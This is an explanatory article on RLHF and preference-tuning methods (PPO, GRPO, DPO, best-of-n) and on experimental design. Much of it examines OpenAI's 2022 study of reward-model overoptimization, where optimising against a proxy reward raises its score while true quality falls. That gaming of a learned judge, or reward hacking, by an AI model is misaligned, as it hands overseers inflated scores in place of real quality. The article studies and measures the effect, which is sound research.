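# Multi-factor studies of RLHF and preference tuning: what each one isolates

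## How preference training works and what it means to vary several choices at once

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a reward formula that an engineer writes in advance. It is best known for its use with large language models, the text-generating networks behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. People compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Preference tuning is a broader term that also covers methods that learn from these comparisons without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. In current practice, RLHF is one of several training stages.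 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

Preference tuning involves many choices, including how large the models are, whose comparisons to use, which algorithm to run, and how closely to keep the model to its starting point. The effect of one choice may well depend on the others. For example, a better automatic judge of responses might make little difference unless training optimizes strongly against its scores, in which case it might help a great deal. Researchers have therefore run experiments that change several choices. Working out which change produced the result depends partly on understanding how the training works and partly on the design of experiments, an old branch of statistics.

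### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that most later work adapts. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a pretrained model that continues text, into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the team trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model is both the starting point for the policy (the language model in training to produce responses) and the fixed reference for measuring how far the policy moves in later steps.

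Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

The usual assumption about how scores relate to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model. In it, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

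$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Only differences enter this loss, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Raw rewards from two reward models therefore have no common zero point, and nobody can rank two policies by the rewards that each earned from its own judge.

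The reward model is also only a stand-in for people. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang's team trained reward models on some labellers and tested them on others, the models predicted the choices of the familiar labellers 72.4% of the time and those of the unfamiliar ones 69.6% of the time. Researchers call such a score the proxy reward. Optimise a policy hard enough against the proxy, and the proxy can keep climbing while real quality stalls or falls, which is overoptimization. (Some experimenters watch this happen by letting a separate reward model play the part of the truth. Its score is the gold reward.)

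A separate reward model is convenient because researchers can train it with ordinary supervised learning and test it in isolation, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out. It also gives experimenters one more part to vary.

### Training the policy against the score

The last step adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to earn high scores without straying too far from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

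The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. It is multiplied by the weight $\beta$ and subtracted from the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference has its reward reduced by $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23 units. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the term is used to keep the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the output.

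Text generation picks discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so nobody can simply differentiate this objective. The classic recipe uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works in rounds:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the algorithm subtracts the KL charge token by token.
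3. A further network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from a half-written response. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of a token is roughly how much better things turned out than that estimate.
4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely.

The fourth step maximises a clipped objective, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) writes out in full. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and under the policy that generated the batch, it is

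$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right].$$

Once $\rho_t$ leaves the band between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this clip to prevent excessively large updates. The clip limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the SFT model. Many small clipped updates can therefore still take the policy far from the SFT model.

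PPO is heavy machinery. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: policy, reference, reward model and value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to one question (64 in that paper's main run), and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

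$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The original GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. Swapping PPO for GRPO therefore changes both the baseline and where the KL penalty is applied.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and with the reinforcement-learning loop. Its derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution,

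$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right).$$

In words: take the reference policy's responses and reweight them by the exponential of their reward. The normalising sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

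The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum, but in practice they differ in more than the loss. PPO trains on on-policy data, which are responses the current policy has just generated, while DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners like to reuse public preference datasets. When the SFT model that generated the responses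 in such a dataset is unavailable, they first fit a reference model to the preferred responses, so changing the dataset can also change the reference model.

Best-of-$n$ requires no policy training. It samples $n$ responses, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising $n$ optimizes the proxy reward more strongly, much as lowering $\beta$ does, so best-of-$n$ is useful for examining a reward model apart from any training algorithm.

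### What a study can vary

Nearly every part of the pipeline has a dial, and turning one dial tends to turn something else.

| Choice | Two possible settings | What easily changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 1.3 and 175 billion parameters | Skill of the starting model; its size relative to the reward model |
| Reward-model size | Smaller or larger than the policy | Accuracy on unseen pairs; the value model, if it starts as a copy of the reward model |
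| Preference data | Human labels or labels from another model | Who wrote the responses, their topics and their length |
| KL penalty | High or low $\beta$ | Distance travelled in the same number of steps |
| Algorithm | PPO or DPO | Source of the responses; presence of a reward model; best learning rate |
| Source of responses | Fixed collection or fresh samples | Compute; how closely the data resemble the current policy |
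| Chain-of-thought | Written reasoning before the answer, or none | Response length and training cost |

The algorithm row groups the most choices under one label. Wang and colleagues classify methods by finer attributes, including the clipping strategy, the baseline, the handling of response length and the form of regularisation. Two methods with different names may differ in five of these attributes or in only one. *DeepSeekMath* offers a coarser scheme with three parts: where the training responses come from, what scores them, and how the algorithm uses the score to raise or lower each token's probability.

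That scheme makes clean comparisons fairly easy to spot. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on correct answers that the SFT model wrote, and its online version differs only in taking the answers from the current policy. On two mathematics benchmarks, the online version was level early in training and clearly ahead later, so the source of the responses explains the gap. Comparing GRPO with that online version is less clean, because GRPO changes the weighting rule and also replaces a right-or-wrong check with a trained reward model.

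### Factors, cells and interactions

In experimental design, a factor is a choice that the researcher varies, its levels are its settings, and a cell is one combination of levels. An invented example has two factors with two levels each: a small or large reward model, and a tight or loose KL penalty. The outcome is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed baseline's.

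| Invented win rates | Tight KL penalty | Loose KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 50 | 54 |
| Large reward model | 52 | 62 |

The main effect of a factor is the average difference in outcome when only that factor changes from one level to the other. Enlarging the reward model adds 2 points under the tight penalty and 8 under the loose one, so its main effect is 5. Loosening the penalty adds 4 points with the small reward model and 10 with the large one, so its main effect is 7.

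An interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. The reward model's effect differs by $8 - 2 = 6$ between the two penalties, and by the usual convention the interaction is half of that, 3. Some papers report the full 6, so the convention is worth checking before comparing two papers. Calculating the interaction from the penalty's effect at each reward model size gives the same result, $(10 - 4)/2 = 3$. Because the interaction is large relative to the main effects, the average gain of 5 points from a larger reward model is far from the gain at either penalty, which is 8 points at one and 2 at the other.

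Suppose a laboratory starts from the cell that scored 50 and changes one factor at a time. It trains a large reward model under the tight penalty (52), then a small one under the loose penalty (54), and stops. Adding the gains of 2 and 4 to 50 predicts 56 for the combination it never trained, but the true score is 62. The error can't be detected from these three runs because a one-factor-at-a-time design contains no information about interactions. The design also uses runs inefficiently, since each of its effects rests on the difference between two scores, while each main effect from the full table draws on all four.

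Suppose that another laboratory trains only two cells, the small reward model with the tight penalty and the large one with the loose penalty, and finds 50 and 62. The difference of 12 is the sum of the two main effects, 5 and 7, but the results would be the same if the effects were 12 and 0, or 0 and 12. The two factors are confounded because they changed together, and no later analysis of these two runs can separate their effects.

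A full factorial design avoids the problem by running every combination of factor settings, but this takes many runs. It was feasible for Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) in *Mind the instructions* because they studied prompting, where each combination requires generating some text but no training. They ran all 1,536 combinations, estimated each main effect as the average change in accuracy across combinations of the other factors, and tested two-way and three-way interactions. The wording of the target instruction was the most influential factor and the one whose effect varied most between setups.

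In preference tuning, each cell needs its own training run. Five factors make 32 cells at two levels each and 243 at three. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, a single comparison run in research on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. In a fractional factorial design, researchers train only a chosen subset of the cells. This saves runs through aliasing, which is deliberate confounding. Typically, researchers let a main effect share its estimate with an interaction they expect to be negligible.

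### One run per cell

The analysis estimates four quantities from the four scores in the invented table: an overall average, two main effects and an interaction. This leaves no data for estimating noise. Without an interaction, the best-fitting scores are 48.5 and 55.5 for the small reward model and 53.5 and 60.5 for the large one. Each real score differs from its fitted value by 1.5 points. The data are therefore equally consistent with an interaction of 3 and with no interaction plus a little random variation in every run, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two. In a bigger grid with one run per cell, the analyst can assume that the most complicated interactions are zero and treat their estimates as noise. But if the assumption is wrong, the noise estimate will include real interactions.

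The amount of chance variation between runs has to be measured. If single runs vary with standard deviation $s$, the interaction estimate from a two-by-two table with one run per cell also has standard deviation $s$, and using $r$ runs per cell reduces it to $s/\sqrt{r}$. Lambert gives figures from the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, who repeated evaluations on 14 models. Re-testing without retraining gave a standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, which scores chat responses with an automatic judge, and 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Retraining with a new seed (the random starting number of a run) adds variation that re-testing can't remove. If that variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the total for a score like AlpacaEval would be about 2.4, and the invented interaction of 3 would be only slightly more than one standard deviation from zero.

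### How far apart the levels are

A grid can rank factors only over the ranges it tests, because there is no natural way to equate a tenfold change in $\beta$ with a tenfold change in parameters. In the invented table, the KL penalty has an effect of 7 and reward-model size has an effect of 5. Suppose the loose penalty had a tenth of the weight of the tight one, and win rate rose steadily with each tenfold cut. Setting the two penalties a hundredfold apart would then have produced an effect near 14, and the penalty would have looked almost three times as important as reward-model size, even though the pipeline was the same. Real curves also bend, and loosening the penalty far enough may reverse the gain through overoptimization.

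In the pretraining study *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 1,000 models to compare mixing in English with tuning the learning rate and weight decay when Arabic text is scarce. They varied weight decay over a 300-fold range, and learning rate and the number of Arabic repetitions over 100-fold ranges each. For their largest model, mixing cut the loss on held-out Arabic text by 12.9% and tuning alone cut it by 3.1%. Both gains are measured against a baseline whose settings the team had already tuned on a small model and carried over by a scaling rule, so the 3.1% is what a second round of tuning adds. If the baseline had used a poorly chosen learning rate, tuning would have looked considerably more important, even though the models would learn in the same way.

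### Four questions for any study

InstructGPT serves as an example for each.

1. Which cells did the researchers run? Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with reward models of 6 billion, because larger ones cost more and could be unstable in training. That is a single line through the grid of policy size and reward-model size. It can show how results change with the policy at that one reward-model size, and it holds no evidence on the interaction.
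2. What else changed with the factor? Along that line the reward model goes from more than four times the policy's size to about a twenty-ninth of it. Anyone who credits a trend to policy size alone has to assume that this ratio does not matter. Tuning effort can travel with a factor in the same way, for instance when authors search ten learning rates for a new method and take the old one's from a previous paper.
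3. What does the outcome measure? Ouyang's main figure is how often labellers preferred a model's output to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Other studies report proxy reward, gold reward, an automatic judge's verdict or accuracy on a benchmark, and a factor can raise one of these while lowering another. The scale matters for interactions in particular. The one in the invented table would vanish if the outcome scale were stretched between 50 and 52 and squeezed between 54 and 62, whereas an interaction in which a factor helps in one column and hurts in the other survives any such stretching.
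4. How many seeds were there, and do the authors report their average or the best? Ouyang's team used three seeds for the reward models in the test on unfamiliar labellers. Lambert advises teams building a final model to run several seeds on their best settings and profit from a lucky one, which is sensible for a product and misleading in a comparison. The best of ten runs will beat a single run of an equally good method ten times out of eleven.

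## OpenAI's 2022 experiments with a simulated judge

Tracking overoptimization requires a trusted judgement of quality at many points in every training run, and collecting that many human judgements costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, used a model as the judge. They built on InstructGPT's models and data, and varied the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data, the size of the policy, the KL penalty and the optimisation method, though not in every combination.

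### A reward model in place of the labellers

The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. A policy fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human-written demonstrations produced pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model scored both, and Gao and colleagues marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of them and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Two smaller ones did little better than chance, and the team dropped them.

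The policy then optimises the proxy reward through PPO or best-of-$n$. The gold model scores the same responses but does not affect training, so the experimenters see both scores, whereas a real developer sees only the proxy score. Because raw rewards have no common zero, the team shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

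One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses is "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically, and the curves below are smooth only because they average over many prompts.

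### Two curves and their peaks

The horizontal axis of the study's plots is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The square root is natural in a simple case where the rewards of the starting policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Raising the average reward by $\delta$ then requires a KL divergence of at least $\delta^2/(2s^2)$ nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is the natural one). Doubling the gain quadruples the KL required, so the largest possible gain is proportional to $d$. In the experiments, proxy rewards eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$.

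Gold rewards rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ the team fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement shrinks.

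Each peak lies where the slope is zero. The best-of-$n$ curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with height $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The reinforcement-learning curve has slope $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting this to zero gives $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, hence

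$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The coefficients in the next table are invented. In the second row of each pair, $\beta$ is 10% lower, as it might be with a somewhat larger reward model.

| Method (invented coefficients) | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Peak $d^*$ | KL at peak | Gold reward at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.8 | 0.18 | 2.22 | 4.9 | 0.89 |
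| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.18 | 5.92 | 35.0 | 1.07 |

The same cut in $\beta$ moves the best-of-$n$ peak out by 11% in $d$ and the reinforcement-learning peak by 32%, because the formula for the reinforcement-learning peak has $\alpha/\beta$ in an exponent. Measured in KL, the reinforcement-learning peak moves by 74%. A small error in the fitted $\beta$ therefore causes a large error in the predicted stopping point for reinforcement learning and a smaller one (19% in this example) in the predicted height of the peak.

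The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite, as the authors acknowledge. They tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which made the slope finite but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of $d$, which needs another parameter, but the best-fitting exponents were small, and a power law with a small exponent is nearly logarithmic. So the formula is a good empirical summary without a derivation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that it also fits methods like DPO.

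### An advance prediction for best-of-n

Reinforcement learning requires an estimate of KL from the policy's own samples. For best-of-$n$ there is a formula. Give each response the fraction $u$ of the starting policy's responses that the proxy ranks below it. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

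$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At $n = 1{,}000$ this gives $6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91$ nats, and at $n = 60{,}000$ it gives $11.00 - 1.00 = 10.00$.

The derivation assumes that no response appears twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a model outputs one of two answers with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, however large $n$ is. They also showed that the error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely response. To guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at $n = 1{,}000$, that probability must be under about one in 20 million. Long paragraphs easily meet this condition, but a short answer such as "A sponge"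 is unlikely to. The best-of-$n$ axis may therefore overstate distances at large $n$, at least on prompts with short answers.

The team chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ and report that the curve predicted the new results accurately. Real forecasts like this are rare in this literature, though this one extended less far than the sixtyfold increase in $n$ suggests. The curve is a function of $d$, which increased only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%.

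Gao and colleagues did not test the reinforcement-learning curve in the same way. In the conference version of the paper, they explain that they chose its form after seeing all the data, then fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked the extrapolation. This can show that the coefficients are stable, but it is not an independent test of the form, because they had already seen the data it was meant to predict. They also did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, the only score that a developer without a gold model can observe.

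### Which combinations the team trained

Every experiment held most of the choices fixed.

| Experiment | Method | Policy size | Reward-model size | Preference data | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model size | Best-of-$n$ and PPO | 1.2B | 3M to 3B | 90,000 comparisons | None |
| Data, one reward-model size | PPO | One size | 12M | Varied | None |
| Data and reward-model size | Best-of-$n$ | One size | All sizes | Varied, fully crossed with size | Not applicable |
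| Policy size, small reward model | Best-of-$n$ and PPO | 1.2B and 6B | 12M | Fixed | None |
| Policy size, large reward model | PPO | 1.2B and 6B | 3B | Fixed | None |
| KL penalty | PPO | 1.2B | 1.2B | Fixed | Several weights |

The third row is a full factorial design in two factors, which was practical because best-of-$n$ doesn't require training a policy. The two policy-size rows together make a two-by-two table for PPO, so in principle they provide evidence on whether the effect of policy size depends on the size of the reward model. The paper describes the results at the two reward-model sizes as similar but doesn't estimate the interaction.

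The study never varies reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty all together. A small or large policy, a 12-million- or 3-billion-parameter reward model, and a penalty that is on or off make eight combinations. The team trained four of these, all with the penalty off. The runs with a penalty used a reward model of intermediate size, so they match none of the eight. No run therefore shows whether a penalty matters more when a large policy optimises against a weak reward model.

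### Reward-model size and data

With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-$n$ coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, the team could use one value of $\alpha$ for every size and let only $\beta$ vary. Larger reward models thus gave higher peaks that came later. This trend covers a thousandfold range of sizes and is the best-supported result in the paper. The paper mentions several seeds only for a plot of best-of-$n$ scores at $n = 1{,}000$, so the noise in the PPO runs is unknown. A smooth best-of-$n$ curve is also weak evidence of low noise, because the team estimated the scores for all intermediate values of $n$ from the same pool of samples.

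The gold model has 6 billion parameters and the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so larger proxies are also more similar to the judge. In the conference version, Gao and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Some of the fall in $\beta$ may therefore reflect the proxies' growing similarity to this particular judge. Separating the effect of similarity from that of size would take gold models of several sizes or families, and the study used only one. The study also can't show how much a larger reward model helps on real benchmarks, where there is no gold model to resemble.

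More preference data also raised the gold reward, but there was a threshold at about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above it, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The team could see this interaction between model size and data only because they had crossed the two factors. They had expected larger reward models to pass the threshold with substantially less data, but this didn't happen. They note that the result contradicts other internal findings at OpenAI and may be an artefact of the setup.

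More comparisons usually also mean more training steps, so the team tested which of the two mattered. They compared one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. The test losses were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655, respectively, while a reward model that always gives both responses the same score has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.693$. Repeating the data also left the gold reward unchanged, whereas new data improved it substantially. Because the second and third runs used the same number of training examples, the difference between them reflects the new data rather than extra training steps.

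The fully crossed table also allowed a comparison between a small reward model trained on plenty of data and a large one trained on little data, when both reach the same test loss. If loss were all that mattered, the two would hold up equally well under optimisation. The authors report weak evidence that they do at $n = 1{,}000$. This would be useful because test loss is easy to measure before any policy training, but the evidence covers only best-of-$n$, which moves the policy a modest distance.

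### Policy size

The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy but gained less from optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. They offer one possible explanation, based on an earlier paper in which Korbak and colleagues treat RLHF as Bayesian inference with the starting policy as the prior. On that view, a larger policy might just model the human demonstrations more accurately, without putting more pressure on the reward model.

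The authors' finding of "weak dependence on policy size" comes from two policy sizes a factor of five apart, whereas the reward models spanned a factor of a thousand. If the effect were log-linear and equally strong in both factors, it would look about four times smaller for policies, because $\log 1000/\log 5 \approx 4.3$. So the experiment doesn't show that policy size matters less than reward-model size. The authors call it a brief exploration and say that trends might appear with more sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later used four policy sizes, still without a full grid.

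The proxy's training data may also confound the comparison between policy sizes. The proxy learned from pairs of responses written by "the policy", but the paper does not specify whether the 6-billion-parameter policy's reward model was trained on that policy's responses or on the smaller policy's. In the second case, the larger policy would start with a reward model fitted to another model's responses. The similar gap between proxy and gold scores for the two policies suggests that this did little harm, but two policies are not enough to tell whether two effects cancelled out.

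### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

In these runs, a heavier KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL distance, but the gold reward at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. A developer could have got the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. At equal KL distance, the proxy reward was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all its other experiments.

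The authors warn most strongly that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they mostly kept PPO's defaults. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, even when the explicit penalty is zero. A different clipping range or learning rate could therefore change the effect of adding an explicit penalty.

Readers asked whether the team had quantified the equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping, in the comments on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the forum post that first author leogao wrote to accompany the paper. The authors replied that they had only observed overlapping gold curves. They had seen the same behaviour in other environments, but had also seen it disappear under other hyperparameters. They had no data on how close a penalised policy is to an early-stopped one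 at the same KL. The two can't be the same policy, since their proxy rewards differ, even though their gold scores are similar.

One reader argued that the equivalence between the KL penalty and early stopping should break down for a very good proxy. If proxy and gold agree, a higher proxy reward at equal KL has to mean a higher gold reward, so the penalty would help. The team instead guessed that the extra proxy reward might vanish once the reward model has few faults left, because penalised runs need many more steps to reach the same KL and might use those steps to exploit the proxy's faults. Under both explanations, the penalty's effect depends on reward-model quality, but in different ways. The team varied the penalty at only one reward-model size, so its runs can't show which explanation is right. Until someone varies both factors together, the finding that the penalty acts like early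 stopping applies only to one pair of models under one set of PPO settings.

### Why KL cannot rank the methods

PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Best-of-$n$ picks among responses sampled from the starting policy, and its KL grows only with $\log n$. Each PPO step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty, the KL grows approximately with the square of the number of steps.

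Distance also doesn't measure whether a change improves the responses. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an earlier post on the same mathematics, notes that "not all nats are equal". Suppose the starting policy opens one response in a thousand with the word "Certainly". A policy that always opens with it, but is otherwise identical, has moved $\log 1000 = 6.9$ nats, further than choosing the best of 1,000 responses would move it, and its responses may be no better. A few well-chosen changes could improve the responses much more while moving the policy only 1 nat.

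The invented coefficients from the first row of each method above show the problem with comparing the two methods at equal distance. At 4 nats, best-of-$n$ earns a gold reward of 0.80 and reinforcement learning (PPO) earns 0.72. At 16 nats, best-of-$n$ has fallen back to 0 and reinforcement learning earns 0.89. The ranking therefore depends on the distance chosen, and the ranking at 16 nats compares PPO with a best-of-$n$ run that would need 24 million samples per prompt. Distance works well as an axis within one method, and the smooth trends with reward-model size depend on it.

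Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy reward as an alternative axis, since both methods optimize it. The two methods look much more alike on that axis, though PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold rewards and then reaches a higher peak gold reward. The comparison used PPO at near-default settings, so a better-tuned PPO might give different results.

### Regressional Goodhart and the fall in quality

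Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper borrows a classification from Manheim and Garrabrant, whose mildest kind is regressional Goodhart: the proxy equals the truth plus independent noise, and selecting for a high proxy partly selects for lucky noise. Write $X$ for the gold reward, $Z$ for the noise and $\hat X = X + Z$ for the proxy. If both are normal with mean zero, the covariance of $X$ with $\hat X$ is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and the standard formula for normal variables gives

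$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1.6. Each further unit of proxy reward adds 0.8 to the expected gold reward. This mechanism alone therefore makes expected quality rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but can never make it fall.

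Quality did fall in the experiments, so there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths beyond it. They interpret the amount by which $\alpha$ falls below the slope of the proxy reward as the regressional effect, and $\beta$ as mostly the extremal effect, which shrinks as reward models grow more robust.

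This reading goes beyond the evidence. One forum reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly, and the authors agreed that the boundary is blurry outside the simple noise model. The reading also depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is well behaved. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

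The curves also yield a prediction about refreshing the reward model. Suppose a team covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay constant and distances add up, the total is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Refreshing adds $\beta d\log k$ to the predicted reward and leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged, so the authors think it would counter the extremal part but not the regressional one. They note that the formula must fail somewhere, because it predicts unlimited reward as $k$ grows. They trained no policy in stages, so the prediction is an extrapolation from single-stage runs.

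### What this gold model leaves out

A simulated judge can measure the damage from learning a judge's preferences imperfectly, but only relative to that simulated judge. The proxies and the gold model share an architecture and similar pretraining, and models with a common background tend to make the same mistakes. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate long or confident answers, exploiting that weakness counts as real improvement. This is the main reason to treat the measured overoptimization as a minimum.

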